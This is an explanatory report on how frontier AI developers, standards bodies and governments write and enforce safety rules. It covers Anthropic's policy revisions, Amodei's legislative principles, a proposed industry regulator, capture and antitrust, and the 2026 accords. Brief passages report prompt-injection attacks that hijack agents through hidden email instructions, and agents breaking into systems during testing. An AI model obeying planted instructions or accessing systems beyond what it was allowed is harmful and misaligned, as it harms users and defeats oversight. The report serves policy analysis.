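Other companies can now cite Anthropic as a reason to weaken their own frameworks, even if they don't adopt its new reports. Several already measure risk relative to their competitors. Suppose three developers each block 99% of dangerous requests, and each reserves the right to do no better than the worst of its rivals. If one drops to 95%, the other two may do the same, and none of them has broken its framework. But Anthropic's new policy also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and the costs are similar. This rule would do more to raise industry standards if competitors adopted it too.

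The effect of a company's revisions on the law depends on how the law uses company frameworks. The EU code has its own list of what a framework must contain, so a signatory can't drop risk tiers because Anthropic has revised its policy. Under SB 53, a developer can rewrite the framework that defines its duties, as long as the new text still covers the required subjects and the developer publishes its reasons for any material change. A company could therefore weaken its own legal duties without a vote in the legislature. This is a practical concern because revisions can be frequent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, its fourth revision in under five months, although Anthropic describes several of the changes as clarifications.

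A company may also do more than it has promised. In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, although its policy did not require this. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's statement that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. He considers six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

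The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one. The author accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a delay like this can't serve as a standard for other developers. They would need to know what triggers it and what has to improve before training can start, and at present Anthropic decides both.

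### Amodei's five principles for legislation

Anthropic supported the transparency laws in California and New York, but in June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Claude Mythos Preview's effect on cybersecurity had convinced him that frontier models posed real risks to finance, infrastructure and national security. He proposed mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block dangerous models, much as the US aviation authority can ground an aircraft.

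The June proposal would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The research threshold would cover rich developers that have nothing on sale yet. Covered developers would have to publish a framework and a risk report at least every six months, both of which Anthropic already published.

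In November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei set out five principles for legislation:

1. Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model before they start to train it and before they use it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models and audit the developers. Regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
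3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. After a large increase in capability, a developer waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses the new model to make the next one more capable.
5. Models that reach a given level of capability have to meet matching standards of safety and security. If they don't, regulators can stop their training or deployment.

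The fifth principle is close to Anthropic's original policy, with a regulator in place of the company. It restores the pause that Anthropic dropped in February. This is consistent with the company's reasoning, since a pause that applies to every developer doesn't put the most careful one at a disadvantage. The regulator would also have to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a problem Anthropic couldn't solve. If it had to prove this in court, the ambiguous biology tests would help it even less than they helped Anthropic.

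Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but doesn't see how to write a rule that a reluctant developer couldn't satisfy with an empty report. He thinks the reports he has read from Anthropic and OpenAI are useful because the companies were trying to inform people. Some politicians object that the principles don't go far enough. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, wants a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose one. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might continue.

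He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and says a company that complies should still be open to lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. An earlier draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress seems to have left states less authority. Mowshowitz thought the draft would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill. Legislators will learn more from the text of Anthropic's next draft than from the principles.

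#### From 14 days to 90

The fourth principle builds on Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait, which applies only to models that advance the frontier and exempts safety and security work. Amodei calls this a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. Researchers would have time to examine each model before it helped build the next. He said the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Under his proposed law, the regulator could also extend the 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

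The cost of waiting depends on how much better the new model is at AI research. Staff can keep working with the old model, so they lose only the extra speed. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days sets a developer back by

delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

| Speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
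| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule would therefore slow developers little while new models speed up research only slightly, and more as self-improvement accelerated, as a speed limit should. The figures also show why Anthropic might accept a 14-day wait on its own but want a law for 90 days. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a company that waited 90 days by itself would fall a month and a half behind with every model. If every competitor waited too, the order would stay roughly the same, at least among the companies the law covered, which would not include Chinese developers.

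Anthropic's trial can show whether a company is able to separate safety research from capabilities research, which a legal rule would also have to do, but it can't show whether 60 to 90 days is the right length. The distinction isn't obvious, since a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning may also help to train a better model. For now Anthropic draws the line itself, which Tech Trenches criticizes. A law would also need to define a large increase in capability, or developers could avoid the wait by releasing several small improvements.

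## The bodies that write standards

Legislators usually leave details, such as what counts as a large increase in capability, to a regulator or a standards body. Formal standards bodies have well-tested procedures, but these take years. Frontier developers are planning a body of their own, which could work faster but would let companies write their own rules.

### From a proposal to a published standard

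ISO writes its AI standards together with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in a joint committee called SC 42. The members of both organisations are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. A researcher who wants a test to become an international standard can't simply submit a paper. The usual route is:

1. A national body or the committee itself proposes the standard, and the committee's members vote on whether to start. Some ideas first spend time as a "preliminary work item", which commits nobody to a standard.
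2. A working group writes a draft. National bodies nominate its experts, who formally speak for themselves, although their employers usually pay for their time.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft and the group revises it. Consensus, in ISO's sense, means that no important group still firmly opposes the text on a substantial point. It doesn't mean that everyone agrees.
4. All national members vote on the full draft over 12 weeks. It passes if at least two thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
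5. If the group then makes technical changes, members vote once more, over eight weeks.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard and review it at least every five years.

ISO normally allows 18, 24 or 36 months from the approval of a proposal to publication. A company can save time by arriving with a finished text. Microsoft did this with its file format for Office documents. The industry association Ecma adopted the format and then sent it to ISO and IEC on a fast track, which begins with the vote on the full draft. In September 2007, 53% of participating members voted in favour and 26% of all votes were against, so the draft missed both thresholds for approval. After revisions, the figures in 2008 were 75% and 14%, and the format became an international standard. Frontier developers could try the same route with a finished test if they found an eligible sponsor.

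Even the normal timetable is slow compared with AI research. If SC 42 had approved a proposal for an SAE test in January 2024, the standard would be due in January 2027 on the 36-month track, long after Google DeepMind's team had moved its main effort away from SAEs. A working group would do better to standardise things that change slowly, such as how to report error rates or how many attempts an attacker gets. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists a comparable baseline for evaluations among the things standards could provide. It also notes that people who agree that standards are important are often unclear about which type they mean.

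#### The European bodies

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, follow similar steps and can adopt an international standard through a parallel vote. Their members must adopt each European standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standard. If the European Commission requested a European standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following this "harmonised" standard meets the legal duties the standard covers.

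In 2023 the Commission asked the two bodies to write standards to support the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline. In October 2025 they decided that the most delayed drafts could skip the final vote if members approved them in the earlier one. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Skipping the vote saves months, but national bodies lose their last chance to reject a text after the working group has revised it.

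The delayed standards are mostly for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, and don't cover frontier models themselves. Developers of frontier models can rely on the EU's code of practice until a suitable harmonised standard exists.

#### Who sits in the working groups

An expert may spend several years on a standard without pay from ISO or CEN, so large companies and consultancies can take part more easily than universities or charities. But an expert from a small organisation can have a lot of influence as an editor, who prepares the text and proposes answers to comments.

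James Gealy works at SaferAI, the non-profit that gave developers' safety frameworks a median score of 18%. According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), he co-edits the European standard on AI risk management. At SC 42, he edits a document on benchmarking and red teaming (testing by simulated attackers) for large language models, and a preliminary item on the safety of AI models. He previously spent fifteen years as an engineer in spacecraft testing and operations.

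Of all formal standards, these documents come closest to frontier developers' research, and they could easily draw on it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the developers' frameworks with international risk management standards to find where they agree and differ. If a later draft includes capability thresholds, they may have come through that comparison. But an editor who knows spacecraft and has studied the weaknesses of company frameworks would probably not copy those frameworks unchanged.

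SC 42's best-known standard so far, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023. It specifies a management system in which a company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems. The standard is based more on ISO's older management standards, such as those for quality and information security, than on research on frontier models, and it sets no limit on a model's capabilities. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, so in this case a frontier developer adopted the standards bodies' approach.

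### The US center and the Frontier Model Forum

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US measurement agency, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI can publish guidance without an international vote, but no company has to follow it.

The US AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines on misuse, first published in July 2024, advise developers to anticipate how people could misuse a model, measure that risk, protect the weights from theft and release the model only when they can manage the risk. This advice closely resembles the frontier safety frameworks that the three leading developers already had, so those developers probably influenced the guidelines.

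The center's testing work relies less on developers. In January 2025 it reported on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Its staff started from AgentDojo, an open test by researchers at ETH Zurich, and tried it on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was the developer's only contribution. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. The center and its British counterpart then developed new attacks, which raised the success rate to 81%. A standard limited to a fixed list of known attacks would have made the agent look fairly safe.

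The center has also used its tests to compare developers. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models it tested. Publishing such a comparison can embarrass a developer that takes no part in American standards work, but it can't force the developer to change anything.

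Government bodies have their own weaknesses. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the center's director, Chris Fall, left in July, leaving it without a permanent head while Washington was discussing who should test frontier models.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In July 2026 xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The Forum has published reports on capability assessments, risk thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessments and the parts of a safety framework. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

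Nearly all of the Forum's technical material comes from developers, since its purpose is to record what its members do and agree on. The material is therefore a good source for a working group that wants to know current practice. However, a report that every member has to accept is unlikely to call any member's practice inadequate. The Forum also doesn't punish members that ignore its advice.

### A self-regulator on the model of FINRA

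The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) licenses American brokers, writes and enforces rules for them, and monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading. It is a private non-profit funded by members' fees and supervised by the SEC, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee it, and industry would provide most of its money. Any model that scored above certain thresholds on the body's chosen benchmarks would count as frontier. Developers would at first submit such models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before release in the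 United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret ones, so that developers couldn't train for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

Hassabis suggests testing models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. He also wants models to produce "human-readable output tokens" so that people can understand their reasoning, which is close to what researchers who study chain-of-thought monitoring have asked for. He does not mention examining activations, although his company uses probes on Gemini.

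The proposal quickly won support from other companies. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of Block and Box among those who endorsed it. Elon Musk of xAI called it "a good starting point for discussions". Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, which Axios identifies as the main disagreement between the two men.

The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. This account comes from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* summarises in Chinese.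 OpenAI did confirm on 15 September that the three companies were working on a body based on Hassabis's idea, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had enough resources for the growing amount of testing and wanted to supplement it, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

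| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join | Voluntary at first, later compulsory for frontier models | Undecided |
| Government role | The SEC supervises it and reviews its rules | Federal oversight | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the industry | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | None announced |

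The last row matters most because a broker that FINRA expels can't easily do business elsewhere in the United States, while a developer that left the Standards Authority could, as far as anyone has said, keep selling its models. Its rivals and customers might think less of it, but that pressure already exists without a new body. Stan notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers.

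A review shortly before release would also come too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. With rules for reporting incidents, other developers would at least learn what had happened.

The authority was due to launch by early 2027. A news aggregator's report that it has already launched is unconfirmed. Reported candidates to lead it include former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. According to 李, the group hadn't yet approached everyone on the list.

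### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a body that is supposed to control an industry comes to serve the companies in it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who would write them. Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has an interest too. He doesn't oppose common standards in general, and BetaKit lists Cohere with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that signed the Paris call.

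Rules can harm competitors without mentioning them. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $40 billion, and 10% for one that brings in $200 million. Incumbents can also choose methods that suit their own products. For example, a standard that assumed the developer could monitor every conversation would be easy to meet for a company that runs its models on its own servers, but impossible for one that lets people download the weights.

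Companies have captured private safety standards before. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic conduit in its electrical code. Many states and cities routinely adopt that code as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, and it was defeated by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt one of the companies, Allied Tube, from antitrust liability. Anyone who paid could join the association, but this openness alone did not prevent capture.

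Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, this sidesteps the accusation of capture. That holds only until a start-up reaches the frontier, when it would have to follow rules that its larger rivals helped to write. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear this will happen to developers of open-weight models. Meta and many of those developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments, but the authority would write the benchmarks that determine when they are included.

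A threshold that rises with the frontier would create the opposite problem. Suppose a model counts as frontier if its score is at least 90% of the best model's. When the best model scores 50, the threshold is 45. A year later the best model scores 80 and the threshold is 72, so a new model that scores 60 is exempt, even though it is more capable than any model that existed a year earlier. This would help small developers but leave a dangerous model untested. A standards body would have to base at least some thresholds on how dangerous a model is, regardless of how it compares with the best one.

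#### The argument from expertise

The developers' best reply is that few people outside their companies know how to test a frontier model well. Hassabis argues that the body needs substantial industry money to hire such people and pay for computing power. Critics of his plan accept part of this. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call qualified testers the scarcest resource and say that expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. Two of the three know the problem from inside the US government, where they were senior AI advisers or officials.

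But the companies have more expertise partly because they control access. Outsiders who can't examine a model's activations or training have little chance to learn how to study them. Apollo Research, METR and the British and American government institutes have built up skill where developers let them in. Even where the companies know most, their expertise is in what a test measures and where it fails, not in how much risk the public should bear. The Basle Committee did not leave that decision to the banks. Developers' expertise is a good reason to include them in the working group, but a weak reason to let them control the pass mark.

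### The antitrust question

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. Courts would almost certainly apply the rule of reason to a shared method for measuring prompt injection. An agreement among three rivals to postpone their next models looks much more like a restriction of output, even if the motive is safety.

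Congress has already given standards organisations some protection from antitrust suits. As the Mercatus Center explains, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act confirms that the rule of reason applies to them and limits the damages they risk. A successful plaintiff can normally claim three times its loss, so $100 million of harm costs the defendant $300 million. An organisation that has notified the authorities of its work risks only the $100 million. The protection doesn't cover the companies that take part. To qualify, an organisation has to be open, balance different interests and offer an appeal, so the Standards Authority might not qualify if three developers ran it alone.

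In September Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded a few days later without naming Anthropic. He said when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off", because they are asking for barriers that protect them from competition. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and that he said President Trump would set AI policy. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much broader request than Amodei's, for an exemption that would let companies slow development together.

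Ferguson had already said in August that competition between model developers was "pretty ferocious", partly because new models appeared almost weekly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A joint slowdown would make releases less frequent, so his suspicion of an exemption is consistent with that view. His suspicion is a weaker argument against shared test methods, which don't stop anyone from releasing a model.

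OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said he saw no need for a waiver for the three companies to discuss safety. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law leaves room for it, citing an earlier statement by the authorities that companies may share information on cybersecurity. Uncertainty about the law's limits may still discourage useful work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of an investigation alone could deter joint testing and information sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, notes that the authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The FTC and the Justice Department have since asked for comments on new guidelines, which the institute wants to cover AI safety.

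Clear guidance of that kind would probably be enough for a body that writes tests. An agreement to stop at a perplexity limit, or to wait 90 days before using a new model, would be much safer for the companies if Congress or a regulator imposed it. FINRA's rules have some protection from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them. The Standards Authority would give up both this protection and the power to compel anyone if it went ahead without federal oversight.

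### Designs that limit capture

FINRA tries to prevent capture by having more public governors than industry governors on its board. Hassabis's proposal also calls for an independent majority, according to TechCentral. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because public members' interests can shift over time. On a board of eleven public and ten industry governors, one public governor who hopes for a job at a frontier developer could decide a close vote.

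An alternative proposal is to fund each part of the work separately. Nobody in the AI industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing software through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which already runs common benchmarks. Research institutes and non-profits with a record of public service would do the evaluations. The main difficulty is finding someone to pay for the definitions. The proposal does not include a funding source for them, and the obvious candidates, governments and foundations, can lose interest.

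They compare a body without this separation to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated. An agency that gave strict ratings could lose customers to a more lenient one, and the same could happen with AI auditors. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license "independent verification organizations" and require each frontier developer to hire one. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praises the bill because these auditors would judge whether a developer's measures are adequate, not only whether the developer follows its own framework. Licensing would keep out incompetent auditors but do less about lenient ones, unless CAISI could also withdraw licences or choose each developer's auditor.

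Nguyen and colleagues also want developers to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models that only staff use, so that a company that dislikes a result can't quietly withdraw either. They would have the body approve a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and treat its early test results as provisional, because the science of measurement is still immature. This approach is sensible, but it favours the process standards that companies find easiest to meet.

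A government agency of the kind Amodei proposes would depend least on the companies' money but more on whoever is in power. According to TechCentral, the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 about a month before Hassabis published his plan had shown that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight. An agency with that power needs to publish its criteria and allow appeals, or developers will learn to satisfy the administration instead of the standard.

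## Voluntary commitments and who checks them

Congress hasn't created the agency that Amodei wants, so at the federal level American developers still set most of their own rules. They announce many of these rules as voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires them to make. Nobody can fine a company just for breaking one. Such a promise can still change what companies do, but how much depends on how exact it is and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

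### What a promise can do without a penalty

A developer that pays for outside testing may worry that a competitor will skip it, save the money and release its model sooner. If both have signed the same voluntary commitments, each at least knows what the other has agreed to do. The Seoul commitments of 2024 seem to have helped spread safety frameworks in this way.

A public promise also makes a lapse easier to expose. Outsiders could see that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause because both versions of its policy were public. But the promise has to be definite, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a vague one, such as a promise to "prioritise" safety research.

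Legislators can later reuse the wording of voluntary commitments, as California did when it made the voluntary practice of publishing a framework a legal requirement. Companies will also find it harder to say a rule is impossible to follow if they have already promised to do what it requires.

The FTC can act against companies that mislead their customers, so a broken promise might also support a legal claim of deception. The FTC would have to show that the company made a claim, that the claim was likely to mislead a reasonable customer, and that it mattered to the customer's decision. It could much more easily pursue a developer that falsely told customers it had hired an external auditor than one that promised "robust" controls, because "robust" has no agreed meaning. A first case usually ends with an order to stop the deception, and the company risks fines if it then breaks the order.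 The threat of a case may also lead company lawyers to prefer vague promises, just as California's fines give developers a reason to promise less.

### How companies kept their promises of 2023

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangers, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish reports on what their models can and can't do. The White House created no way to monitor whether they kept these promises.

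Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each question, a company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may have helped, but the commitments also suited members better because some of the other companies hardly develop models.

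The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They did best on marking AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92%, but eight of them got full marks automatically because they made no models that generate either. The other eight averaged 84%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got a point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

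These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe exactly how it guards its weights. A zero for weight security could mean that a company had weak protection or that it had strong protection and didn't disclose it. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

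Two of the researchers used the same documents to score every item independently, judging whether a company had shown that it kept its word, and they agreed on 76% of the items. That is less impressive than it sounds, because if each gave a point about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half the items by chance (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, which would give a court or a journalist the same trouble.

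The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no record of what the companies would have done without them. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but any company selling a model would do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as compliance. They also recommend that companies report on each promise after, say, six months and explain what they did differently because of it.

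### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Researchers have studied whether a voluntary programme in the American chemical industry improved its members' behaviour. The industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to have a programme for reducing waste, for instance, but didn't specify how much waste to cut. Members assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time researchers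 studied the programme.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used a public inventory in which American factories must report their toxic emissions. They had data on 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Some of the 246 chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so they weighted each one:

E = Σ e_c / q_c

Here e_c is the number of pounds of chemical c that a plant emits, and q_c is the size of an accidental spill that requires emergency action. The value of q_c is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that emits 10 pounds of one of the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol scores 10 + 1 = 11. If it cuts its alcohol emissions by 90%, its total emissions by weight also fall by about 90%, but its score falls only to 10.1. The researchers then compared each plant with others of similar size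 in the same branch of the industry.

King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care helped its members improve faster. In two of their statistical models, members improved significantly more slowly than other companies. The difference was not significant in a stricter model, which relies on what happened when companies joined or left. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did no measurable good. Members may also have seemed to improve more slowly because they reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, or have actually done so because further cuts were harder for them to make.

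Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. A member could truthfully have advertised large reductions, and only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the programme contributed little to them. Similarly, if an AI developer signs a commitment and then publishes better safety results, those results alone don't show that the commitment caused the improvement.

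Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were also more likely to be members, perhaps because membership made them harder to tell apart from cleaner ones. Suppose half the companies in an industry are careful and half are careless. If all the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones join a programme, 56% of its members are careful, so a customer learns almost nothing from membership. If inspectors then expel three quarters of the careless members, the figure rises to 83%, and membership becomes worth having.

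King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the self-regulation of American nuclear power stations, which another researcher had judged highly successful. The nuclear industry's own institute inspected its members and was backed by a government regulator. Twice the institute disclosed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge it.

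The chemical industry's association later introduced third-party verification and a system for disciplining members, according to King in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business). He says his more recent research suggests an improvement. He also says a government report credited his study with a direct role in the change, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. Still, the change is encouraging for AI, because the association added checks to a programme that had begun without them.

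Outsiders would find it much harder to study AI developers this way. The emissions inventory existed because a law required it, and it covered companies that had never joined Responsible Care. No comparable public record shows how often each developer's models misbehave.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee. The controls are meant to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways, according to National Law Review. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no agency supervises it. The accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be or whether the public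 will see the results.

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats the accord as a sign that the United States will keep to self-regulation. But the accord includes a statement that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

The companies' original promises had no dates. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports, and on 3 December some of its members met the companies to set deadlines. (The list of companies at the meeting has SpaceX in place of xAI.) CNA (2026) gives the following dates from the White House's statement:

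- **31 December 2026:** each company forms its internal team and hires an external auditor. It also announces a process for introducing controls that monitor whether its models access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
- **31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for its controls. An independent committee of its board "will aim to" meet by the same date to review compliance.

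The deadlines make the accord much easier to check. From 1 January, anyone can ask a company to name its auditor, and a company without one has missed the deadline. The commitment on board committees is looser, because a company can aim to hold a meeting, fail to hold it, and still keep the commitment.

But the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so at first it may have no agreed standards to check the company's controls against. The statement doesn't include a date for a first audit report, what the minimum standards contain, or whether they will be the same at every company. If each company writes its own, the six auditors could approve quite different sets of controls.

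The Cato Institute likes the accord's flexibility but asks what would happen if a new frontier developer refused to sign. After an accident, a court might eventually treat the accord as the industry's standard of care and hold the developer to it even though it never signed, but the lawsuit could take years. Cato also asks whether a good audit would protect a company from government action. If it did, companies would have a strong motive to look for a lenient auditor.

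### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, six weeks after the accord, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced a broader set of promises. The French presidency published them as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also known as the "Paris declaration."

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies as signatories, but the official list from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs has nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

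| | White House Accord | Paris declaration (Dutch list) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Outside checks | An external auditor | Independent evaluators, "as appropriate" |
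| Publication | Not required | Non-sensitive evaluation findings, in a standard format |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Penalties | None | None |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, and neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the Paris text. Some companies that signed, such as Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, don't build frontier models.

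The declaration asks more of developers than the accord does in one respect, as developers promise to have mechanisms for shutting down any model under their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agree to build a public collection of evaluation material, which could include testing tools and stress test results. Governments promise confidential channels for employees to report serious risks without retaliation.

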